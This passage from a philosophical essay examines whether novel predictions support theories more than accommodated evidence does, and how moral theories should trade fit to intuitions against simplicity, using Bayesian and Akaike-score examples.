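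Zahar's example was the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century by 1915. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves slowly around its orbit, and the pull of the other planets explains over 500 arc seconds of this movement per century (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 45 more, give or take five, were unexplained. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his general theory of relativity predicted an additional 43. According to Zahar, Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct the theory, so this known fact could support it as a newly discovered one would.

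Mercury's anomalous motion played some part in the development of general relativity. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe a 1913 manuscript in which Einstein and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier draft of the theory. The draft yielded only 18 arc seconds. Einstein kept quiet about this result and continued working on the draft for two years, but he listed the result among his reasons when he abandoned the draft. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, argues that he was moved most by a connection he saw between this figure and the draft's failure to deal properly with rotation. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) goes further and describes the anomaly as a target that guided the construction of general relativity.

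So Einstein did use Mercury, at least to reject a draft. But he did not adjust the new theory until it yielded 43, and it had no spare constant to adjust. Worrall's later work suggests a better test, whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory. Einstein seems to have thought he didn't. Janssen and Renn quote a 1952 letter in which he told the physicist Max Born that his equations would be convincing even if Mercury's orbit had shown no such motion. On Worrall's test, Mercury still counts as use-novel. Use-novelty suits ethics better than temporal novelty does, because people already know what they think about most ordinary cases.

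### Does prediction matter in itself?

Use-novelty is puzzling because it makes the support for a theory depend on the theorist's thoughts, and her hopes and intentions do not seem relevant to whether the theory is true. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds that predictivism seems to make ignorance a virtue. We normally expect a good reasoner to use all the evidence she has, but a theorist who ignores some of it can later claim it as a prediction.

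Most predictivists now respond to this by retreating from a strong view to a weak one. According to strong predictivism, prediction is in itself better than accommodation. According to weak predictivism, a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory, or in how the theorist arrived at it. If we could inspect that merit directly, we would no longer need to know who predicted what. The philosopher Roger White called the weak view uncontroversial, and even some self-described opponents of predictivism accept a version of it.

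Hardly anyone still defends the most extreme view, that a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued for this in 1984 on the ground that such evidence could never have refuted the theory. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, by Hitchcock and Sober, gives a counterexample. Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built her hypothesis to fit the reading, yet the reading supports it very well. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has explained where Giere's argument goes wrong. If we calculate the average of a class's test scores, the result will fit the scores whatever they are, but it does not follow that the particular average we got would have fitted them even if it were false.

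### Foretelling a hundred coin tosses

Maher offered an influential thought experiment. A man watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reports the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. We would put the chance of heads at about a half. In a second case, a woman writes down a random-looking list of a hundred results before the coin is tossed, and the first 99 tosses match her list. If her last entry is heads, we would bet heavily on heads. The man and the woman may have made the same claim about all hundred tosses, and the same 99 results agree with it. But her success is strong evidence that she has a reliable way of predicting tosses, whereas he could match the results just by recording them.

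Maher thought predictions matter in science for the same reason. Before Mendeleev, chemists thought looking for patterns among the elements was little better than guesswork. When John Newlands presented one pattern in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Mendeleev's successful predictions were evidence that his method worked, and therefore evidence for its other results.

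Marc Lange pointed out that the effect nearly disappears if the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. We then expect the alternation to continue, and it matters little to us whether the person had seen the tosses beforehand. Weak predictivism would lead us to expect this, because once we can see what connects the results ourselves, the predictor's track record gives us little further evidence.

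### Ten verdicts, predicted or accommodated

A numerical example illustrates Maher's reasoning. Suppose an AI system has a method for producing moral theories, and we think there is a 0.1 chance that the method is reliable. A reliable method here is one whose theories always match people's reflective verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are true. If the method is unreliable, its theories do no better than guessing whether people will call an act permitted or wrong. The system produces a theory that correctly predicts ten verdicts not used to build it.

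A reliable method was certain to get all ten right. An unreliable one had a chance of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the method is reliable is now

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.99.

Now suppose that the system had the same ten verdicts in advance and built its theory to fit them. Either kind of method would have managed that, so both chances are 1, and the probability is

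(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1,

which is where we started. The difference carries over to the next case. After ten successful predictions, the chance that the theory matches an eleventh verdict is over 0.99. After ten accommodations it is 0.55, since there is a 0.1 chance that the method is reliable and otherwise we are tossing a coin.

Some of the assumptions behind this result are harmless. Nobody expects a perfect method, but if a reliable one is right only nine times in ten, ten successes still raise its probability to about 0.98. Other assumptions matter a great deal:

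- **An unreliable method only guesses.** If the cases are so easy that even a poor theory gets each one right nine times in ten, ten successes raise the probability from 0.1 only to 0.24.
- **The cases are independent.** If all ten are versions of the same dilemma, one lucky guess may settle them all, and the probability rises to just 0.18.
- **We start with some doubt, but not too much.** If we gave the method a one in a million chance of being reliable, ten successes would bring it to about one in a thousand. If we were already certain that it was reliable, they would add nothing. Hudson (2006), in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, makes the same point about Mendeleev: his predictions were valuable because chemists doubted his theory.
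- **Accommodation is easy.** The probability stays at 0.1 only if an unreliable method was bound to fit the ten verdicts once it had them. That is true of a method that can add an exception for every awkward case. It is much less true of one that has to fit three hundred verdicts on a single page, and if such a page does fit, the fit is some evidence for the method even though nobody predicted anything.

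### Other things a prediction may reveal

White's account resembles Maher's. He compares a theorist to an archer whose aim at the truth may be good or bad. If she designed her theory to entail some fact, the design explains why she ended up with a theory that entails it, and we learn nothing about her aim. If she did not, her success is evidence that she aims well. White regards this as a strong form of predictivism because he thinks prediction would keep its advantage even for a scientist who had all the relevant evidence. She still could not be quite sure how far to trust her instruments and her own standards of judgement, and she would learn something about both from a successful prediction. The label "strong" is debatable, since prediction matters as a sign of reliability on White's account too.

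Eric Barnes thinks we should ask why a theorist endorsed her theory rather than how she came up with it. A scientist who publicly backs a theory before anyone has checked one of its consequences must have had other reasons for believing it. If the consequence turns out to be true, this supports those reasons as well as the theory. A scientist who endorses a theory because it fits the known data gives us no comparable evidence about her background beliefs.

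Peter Lipton worried more that a theorist who has to accommodate an awkward fact may fudge the theory. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A careful colleague could see that this fitted badly with everything else they believed about matter, but people judge their own repairs generously. So when we know that a theorist was trying to fit a result, we have a reason for suspicion. A prediction doesn't raise this suspicion, because a theorist can't fudge a theory to fit a result she hasn't seen.

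Hitchcock and Sober identify a more specific danger, overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every data point has probably captured the errors along with the pattern, and will do worse on new data. Whether moral theories overfit people's verdicts in the same way depends on how much error the verdicts contain. Suppose Penny builds a theory from the first half of some data and correctly predicts the second half, while Annie looks at all the data before proposing a theory. If we know nothing else about their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted, and we have no such evidence about Annie. But if we can examine both theories, we can score each for how well it fits and how many adjustable parts it has, and then it no longer matters who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober therefore defend predictivism only for some situations, and take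 no position on how common those are in science.

Worrall's account relies least on facts about the theorist. He divides a theory into a core and some details that the core leaves open. The core of Copernicus's astronomy is that the earth and the other planets circle the sun. This almost immediately implies that a planet will sometimes appear to move backwards, because the earth overtakes it. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, could get the same result only by adding a smaller circle to each planet's path and adjusting its size. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's core idea, but it supports Ptolemy's adjusted version only if we already have some other reason to put the earth at the centre. Worrall treats whether a theorist used a result to build the theory as a rough guide to this logical difference.

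### What the critics get right

In his treatise on probability, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Someone who proposes a hypothesis before the data are in usually has some prior ground for it. That ground and the data together make a better case than the data alone, and we mistakenly credit the timing. If the hypothesis was a mere guess, Keynes thought, it gains nothing from having come first.

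Colin Howson turned this into an argument about probabilities. Suppose two general theories each have a 0.2 chance of being true. One directly implies a certain result. The other has a parameter with ten equally likely values, and we use the result to pick the one value that fits. That fitted version had a prior probability of only 0.02, a tenth of the general theory's. Since the first theory and the fitted version both imply the result, learning it leaves the odds between them at ten to one in favour of the first. The first theory's advantage therefore comes from its higher prior probability, rather than from prediction counting for more than accommodation. Hudson adds that if the adjustable theory had been far more plausible to begin with, its fitted version would have been the more probable of the two.

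Howson and the physicist Allan Franklin also imagined a Mendeleev who works out his table in private, publishes it only after chemists have found the new elements, and later reveals that he had it before the discoveries. They thought it absurd that this revelation should change how well the elements support the table. This is a good objection to temporal novelty but a weaker one to use-novelty. As Hudson replies, a predictivist can agree that the revelation is irrelevant so long as Mendeleev would not have needed the new elements to construct the table.

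In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) use a murder case to show that a prediction can count for more than a later fit even on the critics' premise that support depends only on how probable the evidence is on each theory. Police see a man, closely modelled on a real defendant in California, running from a park with a murdered drug dealer's blood on his clothes. Mortera and Thompson estimate that this and other early evidence makes it 97 per cent likely that he is the killer. He says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" do it, in a city where about one person in a hundred is a Pacific Islander. DNA from the scene turns out to be about three hundred times more probable if a Samoan left it. If the man told his story before he knew of the DNA report, the probability of his guilt falls to 36 per cent. If he already knew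 of it, the probability is over 90 per cent, because a guilty man who had read the report would have told the same story.

The order of events matters here because it changes how likely a liar was to say what the defendant said. But the blood on his clothes is equally good evidence whenever the police find it. So we should not expect new evidence always to count for more than old. We have to ask in each case whether someone could have shaped the theory to fit the evidence, or the evidence to fit the theory.

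Syrjänen doubts that this leaves predictivists much to defend. He accepts that overfitting, fudging and hunting through data for chance patterns are real faults, but argues that they are faults of bad accommodation, and that prediction has problems of its own. A scientist whose reputation depends on a prediction has a motive to see it come true. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén argues from this that accommodation has an advantage, since someone who forms her theory after collecting the data had less reason to doctor them. He thinks prediction may still have other advantages. Syrjänen thinks any advantage of prediction is usually small, and that a theorist can often make up for it by accommodating more evidence.

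Syrjänen also argues that competition among scientists weakens the inference from successful prediction to truth. When many people try many theories over a long period, some will succeed by luck. If a thousand methods all guess at ten yes-or-no verdicts, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will get every verdict right, and we will hear about that one. This would hardly matter if one method in ten were reliable, as in the calculation above, because about a hundred reliable methods would pass alongside a single lucky one. But if only one method in a thousand is reliable, a perfect score is about as likely to come from luck as from reliability.

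The critics have a strong case that prediction doesn't matter in itself, but a weaker case against using it as a sign of how soundly a theory was reached, because we often cannot check that directly. We rarely know how many theories a scientist tried and discarded, and we may know even less about how an AI system arrived at the principles it proposes.

### When a prediction counts

A successful prediction must meet three conditions to give a theory the kind of support predictivists have in mind. The most obvious is that the theorist did not use the result to build the theory. Many scientists now show this by preregistration, publishing a hypothesis and a plan to test it before they collect the data. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi argues that every version of predictivism supports the practice, though for slightly different reasons.

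A correct prediction may not count for more than a fit made afterwards if the new case is too similar to the old ones. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph tissue from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.98 on images from the same hospital that were not used in training, and 0.94 on images from a second hospital, which prepared its slides differently. Pizzochero and Ratti count the successes at the first hospital as accommodation, because the new images contained the same patterns as the old ones. The successes at the second hospital are more informative, since a network that relied on quirks of the first hospital's slides would have failed there. Similarly, a moral theory fitted to dozens of trolley problems gains little support from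 matching one more. With an AI system, another difficulty is that its training data may already contain the test cases.

The result must also be improbable if the theory is false, especially if one of its serious rivals is true. General relativity implied that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arc seconds. Einstein's 1913 draft implied about half as much, and a rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström implied no bending. Astronomers could therefore tell the three apart by measuring the effect during the eclipse of 1919. A moral theory gains almost no support from predicting that people will condemn torture for fun, because every serious rival predicts this too. The hospital pump is a better test, since principles that give the same verdicts on Switch and Footbridge can give different verdicts on it.

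Finally, the test must be able to come out against the theory. Popper complained that followers of Marx and Freud could explain whatever happened, so nothing could count against their theories. Ross's five duties carry a similar risk, because a defender who hears people's verdict first can always then decide which duty was weightier. To test such a theory, someone has to fix the weights and work out the verdict before learning what people think. The people giving the verdicts must also not know what the theory implies. Mortera and Thompson note that historians have accused Newton and Mendel of slanting their data towards the results they expected, perhaps without realising it.

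## Should a moral theory fit every intuition or give up some fit for simplicity?

A theory that matches every verdict people give will match their mistakes too. Suppose each verdict has a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that a hundred verdicts are all right is then 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If any of them is wrong, a theory that fits them all is false, because it implies a false verdict.

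In *Overfitting and heuristics in philosophy* (2024), Williamson urges philosophers to handle their evidence more as scientists do. A draft chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), shows what goes wrong when a curve is made to fit every measurement. For ten measurements, we can always find an equation with ten adjustable numbers whose curve passes through all of them, including any that are wrong. The curve will almost certainly miss an eleventh measurement. Fitting that one too takes an equation with eleven adjustable numbers, and the new curve may look nothing like the old one away from the points. Scientists usually prefer a simpler curve that misses some points, which makes a bad measurement easier to spot because the curve cannot bend to reach it.

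Taking more care over each verdict doesn't solve this. Williamson thinks many of our judgements come from rules of thumb that all humans share, which can mislead everyone in the same way. For example, if we take one grain from a heap of sand, it seems that a heap must remain. But if that were always true, we could remove every grain and still have a heap. Asking more people or thinking harder with the same rule of thumb won't expose such an error.

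Philosophers who treat one counterexample as fatal to a theory are especially vulnerable to error, because a single mistaken verdict can make them permanently reject the true theory. Williamson calls such methods "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg.

### Kant's exception for husbands

Williamson's case studies come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language (see Greco's 2025 review), but Powers makes the same diagnosis in ethics in *Moral Overfitting*. He distinguishes moral laws, which hold without exception and help to make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only take a description of a case and return a verdict. A model can be useful even if it is strictly false. For example, biologists have no law of cell membranes, but their model predicts quite well what will get into a cell.

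Powers's main example of an overfitted moral model is Kant on marriage. Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means does not distinguish between men and women, and it seems to rule out any marriage in which the wife is subordinate. Yet Kant also wrote of the husband's superiority to the wife, and people around him saw nothing wrong with unequal marriage. To fit their view, the principle needs an added clause saying that husbands are superior. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

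The clause also causes problems outside marriage, because it implies that women may have lower incomes and a lesser place in public life. Without the clause, the principle conflicts with the common verdict, and that conflict might have led someone who trusted the principle to doubt the verdict. Adding the clause removes the conflict and so hides this possible reason for doubt.

This is easy to see now that we know the verdict was false, but Powers thinks that even someone who accepted the verdict could have noticed that the clause made a simple, general principle more complicated and specific. That is a reason to suspect the clause, but it doesn't refute it. Thomson's claim that we may turn an existing threat onto fewer people also looks like a special exemption, but may still be true.

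### Which cases should a theory fit?

Ethicists can keep adding clauses to a moral principle to fit new trolley problems. Powers found 25 cases listed under the trolley problem in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many of them with variations. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. If we turn the trolley, it will hit one person, and the collision will stop the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the collision has no effect on the tractor, which stops because the trolley presses a switch as it turns. When a principle gives the wrong answer in a case like this, ethicists usually revise it and move on to the next case.

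Powers doubts that the usual scientific remedies will work here. A weather forecaster can check a prediction by looking at the sky, but we have no similar way to check whether we may turn the trolley. We also can't rely on what most theories agree on, because they disagree about the cases we most want to settle. Powers also doubts that ethicists have enough good cases to set some aside for testing, and would use simplicity only to break ties.

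Powers proposes that we revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of moral evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both Switch and Footbridge. Powers suggests that we might have to add something about tractors or causal roles to generate the Tractor Cases. If so, a model of harming one to save many may give a strange answer in those cases without needing revision.

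The rule probably doesn't exclude these cases, since in both of them someone harms one person to save five. Thomson's looped side track raises a more serious problem. It is nearly as contrived as the Tractor Cases, but the idea that we must not use people fits Switch and Footbridge and fails only on the loop, so the idea survives only if we exclude the loop. An ethicist who can choose which cases count can protect a favourite theory just as well as one who can add clauses to it. The restriction would be fairer if ethicists agreed on the rule before they worked out what any theory implied. Powers also accepts that the restriction suits only models. Anyone who claims to have found a moral law has to get the Tractor Cases right.

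### Living with counterexamples

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, would count counterexamples against a theory but let a good theory survive some of them. He starts from a difference between ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases like this one. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge, and most epistemologists took this to refute the definition. Utilitarianism faces equally vivid cases, such as punishing an innocent person for the general good, but ethicists rarely regard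 them as immediately refuting it.

Weatherson thinks the ethicists have the better policy. A utilitarian can admit that punishing the innocent always *seems* wrong and still hold that in rare cases it isn't. After all, slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. He proposes to judge a theory by how few counterexamples it has, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it relies on theoretically significant concepts, and how simple it is. A list of all our intuitions would have no counterexamples, but he denies that such a list is a theory. A theory that contradicts nearly all our intuitions is false for that reason.

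Weatherson thinks a counterexample does less damage to a theory when the intuition is weak or the case is fantastic, and much less when we can explain why the case misleads us. A utilitarian might say that killing patients for their organs would nearly always do more harm than good in real hospitals, so we have learned to recoil from it, and we still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that the killing will do good. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to invent one like it after the fact for any intuition one dislikes. The explanation would be more convincing if we could use it to predict other cases in which people will recoil from something harmless.

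### Scoring fit against complexity

Neither Powers nor Weatherson gives a rate at which to exchange fit for simplicity. Statisticians have one. In the 1970s Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well a model fitted to one set of data will predict more data from the same source. In its simplest form, the score is

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. A score closer to zero is better.

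Suppose we have verdicts on 100 cases, and a theory with two principles matches 84 of them. We can treat it as a model that expects people to agree with it 84 per cent of the time. The log-likelihood is then 84 ln 0.84 + 16 ln 0.16, or about −44.0. If each principle counts as one parameter, the score is −46.0. (The error rate is a parameter too, but every theory has one, so it makes no difference to the comparison.) A rival with twelve principles might match 88 verdicts, or 92:

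| Theory | Verdicts matched | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two principles | 84 | −44.0 | −46.0 |
| Twelve principles | 88 | −36.7 | −48.7 |
| Twelve principles | 92 | −27.9 | −39.9 |

With 88 matches, the complex theory fits the known verdicts better but has a worse score, so we should expect the simple theory to do better on new cases. With 92 matches, the complex theory scores much better. The ranking changes at 90 matches, where the complex theory's score is −44.5. Its ten additional principles must therefore add about six matches in total for it to outscore the simple theory.

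The weak point of this calculation is the parameter count. If three of the twelve principles are special cases of the others, the complex theory has nine parameters, its score with 88 matches improves to −45.7, and it narrowly beats the simple theory. The simple theory may also have more parameters than its two principles suggest. Perhaps those principles mention harm and using people, and its author had to make three further choices about what those words cover to match the 84 verdicts. It would then have five parameters and a score of −49.0, and it would lose to the complex theory.

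Even for mathematical models, Williamson regards the number of parameters as only a rough sign of flexibility. He points out that we can encode any list of numbers in a single number, and so turn a model with many parameters into a model with one. He also notes that a wave with three parameters can fit almost any data if its peaks are close enough together, yet scientists would prefer a smooth curve with four unless they had some reason to expect waves. When the philosophy journal *Argumenta* called for papers on his book, it listed as an open question whether formal models could make the flexibility of philosophical theories precise.

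A further difficulty is that moral principles are not numbers we can adjust up or down. An ethicist who picks one exception out of a thousand possible ones has many more chances to match the verdicts by luck than counting that exception as one parameter would suggest. But if someone wrote down all twelve principles without using any of the 100 verdicts, no penalty is needed. The verdicts are then use-novel, and the 88 matches directly measure how well the theory predicts.

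### Noisy intuitions and biased ones

How much fit we should give up also depends on how often intuitions are wrong. Hanson (2002) argued in *Why health is not special* that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the moral principles we should prefer. He thought this might lead us as far as utilitarianism, but not necessarily. Jonathan Weinberg makes a similar argument about theories of knowledge in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*.

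Nick Beckstead developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. We start with some confidence in each moral theory, based partly on general standards such as simplicity, and revise it as we consider cases. If intuitions are noisy, each case should change our confidence only a little. Beckstead thinks they are very noisy. He cites the moral errors of past societies, psychological research on bias, and proofs that some of our firmest moral convictions cannot all be true.

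A simple calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose we initially think a simple theory is 100 times as probable as a complicated one, but the complicated one matches four more verdicts. If each verdict has a 0.9 chance of being right, each extra match multiplies the odds in favour of the complicated theory by 0.9/0.1, or nine. Four matches multiply them by 6,561, making the complicated theory about 66 times as probable as the simple one. If each verdict has only a 0.6 chance of being right, four matches multiply the odds by about five, and the simple theory is still about 20 times as probable as the complicated one.

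Beckstead argues that armchair reasoning can work in much the same way as reasoning from collected data, in reply to the objection that ethicists do not collect any. For example, a student who wonders whether every differentiable function is continuous can try some examples and become more confident with each one, before finding a proof.

But the argument for simplicity works best when the errors in our intuitions are random. If people's intuitions all err in the same direction, a simple principle may fit those errors very well, and preferring simple theories would then not guard against them. For example, "Favour your own group over strangers" is a simple principle that would match many prejudiced verdicts.

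Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, believes that there are objective moral truths and that intuitions are our evidence for them, but he would discount the intuitions most open to bias. He says we should look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and set aside those that few people share or that flatter our own society. We should also distrust intuitions that favour ourselves or behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. He thinks we should reject most of conventional sexual morality on these grounds.

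Sharon Street has objected that if our intuitions are thoroughly contaminated, checking some of them against others gets us no closer to the truth. Huemer replies with an example in which a detective separately questions six witnesses to a robbery about the getaway car's number plate. Two give the same number and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number that two of them gave is almost certainly right, because they would be very unlikely to give the same wrong number by chance. This is a good reply if the witnesses are independent, but people who share a culture and an evolutionary history are more like witnesses who have talked to each other.

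Huemer also replies, more convincingly, that biases push our intuitions in particular directions and that we can identify the suspect ones without relying on any moral claim. His rules therefore have an advantage over a free choice of cases, since psychologists can investigate whether self-interest distorts a verdict without knowing which moral theory the verdict supports.

He expects emotion and upbringing to distort intuitions about particular cases, and about mid-level rules such as "adultery is wrong", the most. They distort intuitions about very general principles less, but we tend to accept such principles after thinking only of typical cases. He puts most trust in formal principles, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

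Formal principles can conflict with popular moral views. Suppose one act would cost Carol one unit of welfare and give Dan two, while another would cost Dan one and give Carol two. Many people think it wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit, at least if the harm is of a certain kind. On that view, each act may be wrong. Yet doing both leaves Carol and Dan each one unit better off, which seems fine. Huemer finds it plausible that if two acts are each wrong, whether or not we do the other, doing both is wrong. So he suggests that we may have to give up the intuition against such harm.

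As Huemer anticipates, defenders of that intuition can reply that the harm to Carol is no longer of the forbidden kind once the other act makes up for it. Similarly, if two drugs are each poisonous alone but cure a patient together, a doctor may give both even though she must not give either by itself.

### Is the truth likely to be simple?

The Akaike score estimates how well a theory will predict people's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are true. If everyone makes the same mistake, a theory that includes the mistake will score better. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, does not apply Akaike's method to philosophical accounts of our norms, because such accounts are meant to explain what makes a judgement correct, not to predict what people will judge. We need another argument to show that simpler moral theories are more likely to be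 true.

Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* adapts an example from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because they would be very unlikely to write the same words independently. Similarly, we think it wrong to injure people, to break promises and to fail to return kindness. A pluralist like Ross explains this by several separate duties, whereas a more unified theory appeals to one feature that all these acts share, perhaps that they cause suffering.

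Suppose there are *n* possible duties. On the pluralist hypothesis, the duties are separate and each may or may not be real, so there are 2^*n* possible patterns of moral facts. On the unified hypothesis, a single feature makes acts wrong, so if there are *m* candidates for that feature, there are only *m* possible patterns. With ten possible duties and twenty candidate features, and with patterns equally likely on each hypothesis, the actual pattern has a probability of 1/1,024 on the pluralist hypothesis and 1/20 on the unified one. By Bayes' theorem, learning the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of the unified hypothesis by about 51. The unified hypothesis is then more probable, unless pluralism was more than 51 times as plausible to begin with.

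This result depends on treating all 1,024 patterns as equally likely. A pluralist might instead think from the start that each of the ten duties has a 0.9 chance of being real. The actual pattern, on which all ten are real, then has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is seven times as high as 1/20. Zhao could object that this pluralist is using moral knowledge, when we are supposed to estimate these chances before we know any particular moral facts. But it is hard to see how someone with no moral knowledge could list twenty features that might matter morally.

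The argument depends on which features that list includes. "Causes suffering" is a natural candidate, but "is an act of a kind on Ross's list" might also qualify. If every possible grouping of the ten kinds of act counts as a feature, *m* rises to 1,024 and the unified hypothesis loses its advantage. The argument therefore works only if we already prefer natural features to artificial ones.

Lange's paper suggests another doubt. He points out that a coincidence calls for a common explanation when the shared feature is very specific, as when two essays agree in thousands of words. Injuring someone and breaking a promise have only their wrongness in common, and since many acts are wrong, this is not much of a coincidence. Lange also notes that we can tailor a complex theory until it implies the evidence with certainty. If Ross's actual list contains all ten duties, it implies them with certainty,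 so its disadvantage must lie in a lower prior probability, as in Howson's argument about theories with adjustable parameters.

Lange prefers to argue from the record of science. Very different systems have often turned out to share an explanation. Einstein, for example, gave a single account of the electric currents produced by moving a magnet near a wire and by moving the wire near a magnet. Such successes are some evidence that other striking similarities have a common explanation. But Lange accepts that simplicity can also count against a theory. In sociology, for example, a very simple explanation is often an oversimplification. Pluralists and their opponents are arguing about something close to whether morality is more like electricity or society in this respect.

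So far we have supposed that both hypotheses fit our judgements equally well, but Zhao allows that a unified theory will often fit worse. Suppose that it misses two of our ten judgements, while a list of separate duties matches them all, and that the unified theory starts with the odds at 51 to one in its favour. If each judgement has a 0.9 chance of being right, each miss divides those odds by nine, which puts the list slightly ahead. If the chance is 0.8, each miss divides them by four, and the unified theory stays ahead of that list by about three to one. Even then, pluralism in general might be more probable than the unified theory, because many slightly different lists would fit almost as well.

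Zhao thinks this explains why realists disagree about how far to revise common sense. Ross thought the basic duties in his theory were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so no gain in simplicity could compensate for denying any of these duties. He wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Huemer thinks many of our intuitions are false, so he can accept a theory that contradicts a large number of them.

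Portmore does not count simplicity as a virtue. In *Moral Theory*, the opening chapter of a book in progress, he recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He warns against underfitting, in which a theory misses a real pattern in the data, as well as overfitting. In practice his view may be fairly close to that of philosophers who favour simplicity, because a theory that unifies many verdicts under a few principles is usually simple too. But he has a point about simplicity by itself, since "Every act is permitted" is as simple as a moral theory can be and is no better for it.

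### Simplicity without moral truth

Zhao's main conclusion is that his argument for simplicity presupposes moral realism, in a broad sense that allows moral truths to depend on our minds. One theory can be more likely than another to match the moral facts only if there are such facts. Anti-realists deny that there are, so they need a different reason to let simplicity overrule their intuitions, and Zhao argues that the obvious reasons fail.

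Convenience is a weak reason to prefer a simpler moral theory, since most people judge everyday cases without effort, whereas utilitarianism, though simple, can require elaborate calculations. Shelly Kagan appealed instead to fairness, arguing that we should reject any moral distinction that no deeper distinction explains, just as we reject a slaveholder's distinction between people of different skin colours. Zhao replies that most of us, on reflection, still accept some unexplained distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Kagan must also accept an unexplained distinction, since nothing deeper explains why it matters whether an act produces the most good. Finally, some philosophers just like general principles, but that taste is a poor basis for condemning people who don't share it.

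Zhao seems to be right that anti-realists cannot easily use simplicity to overturn common verdicts, but they can still use it to predict them. Someone who only wants to know how people will judge new cases has reason to choose the two-principle theory over the twelve-principle one with 88 matches, because the two-principle theory has a better Akaike score. They don't need to believe in moral truth to make this choice. However, the score gives no reason to think that people were mistaken in the 16 cases where they disagreed with the two-principle theory.

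### Choosing between theories with the same verdicts

Predictive power cannot separate deontically equivalent theories, but other virtues might. The best-known candidate is fit with what Mark Schroeder calls the Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to do what is best. Some consequentialists prefer the consequentialized copy of the ban on killing to the original because the copy seems to fit this idea. Schroeder doubts that it does, since it ranks outcomes relative to each agent.

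*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* describes Portmore's response, which replaces the idea with the principle that it is always permissible for an agent to bring about the outcome she has most reason to prefer. This principle does not mention goodness relative to a person, but it may give up the advantage, because a defender of the ban can accept it and add that Ann has most reason to prefer the outcome in which she does not kill.

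Defenders of the ban can claim a virtue that Baumann calls independence from axiology, the theory of what is good. They do not derive the ban from the value of outcomes, so they do not need the copy's implausible ranking of outcomes. Non-consequentialist copies of utilitarianism do not automatically have this virtue. If such a copy requires killing one person to save fifty, its defender cannot also appeal to the inviolability of persons.

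Copying usually makes a theory more complicated as well. Classical utilitarians need to consider only pleasure and pain, but a consequentialist who copies Ross also has to consider broken promises and ingratitude when ranking outcomes. Someone who copies utilitarianism with a set of duties may need long instructions for weighing them. How much simplicity is lost depends on the theory, so Baumann thinks we have to compare each pair of theories separately.

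None of these virtues breaks the tie between Parfit's three theories, which are about equally simple. His rule-consequentialism does not respect the Compelling Idea, because it can forbid the act with the best outcome if that act would break a generally beneficial rule. It also does not need a peculiar ranking of outcomes, so the Kantian and contractualist theories gain no advantage over it from their independence from axiology. When theories do differ in their virtues, Baumann knows of no convincing way to weigh one virtue against another. A realist could try to convert each virtue into a probability of truth, as Zhao does with simplicity, but would first need to estimate how much more likely a theory is to be true if it respects the Compelling Idea.

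## Is it circular to test a moral theory against human verdicts?

Ethicists measure a moral theory's fit against human verdicts, whether or not they also reward it for being simple. Critics often object that this is circular. They may mean several things by this, which need different answers.

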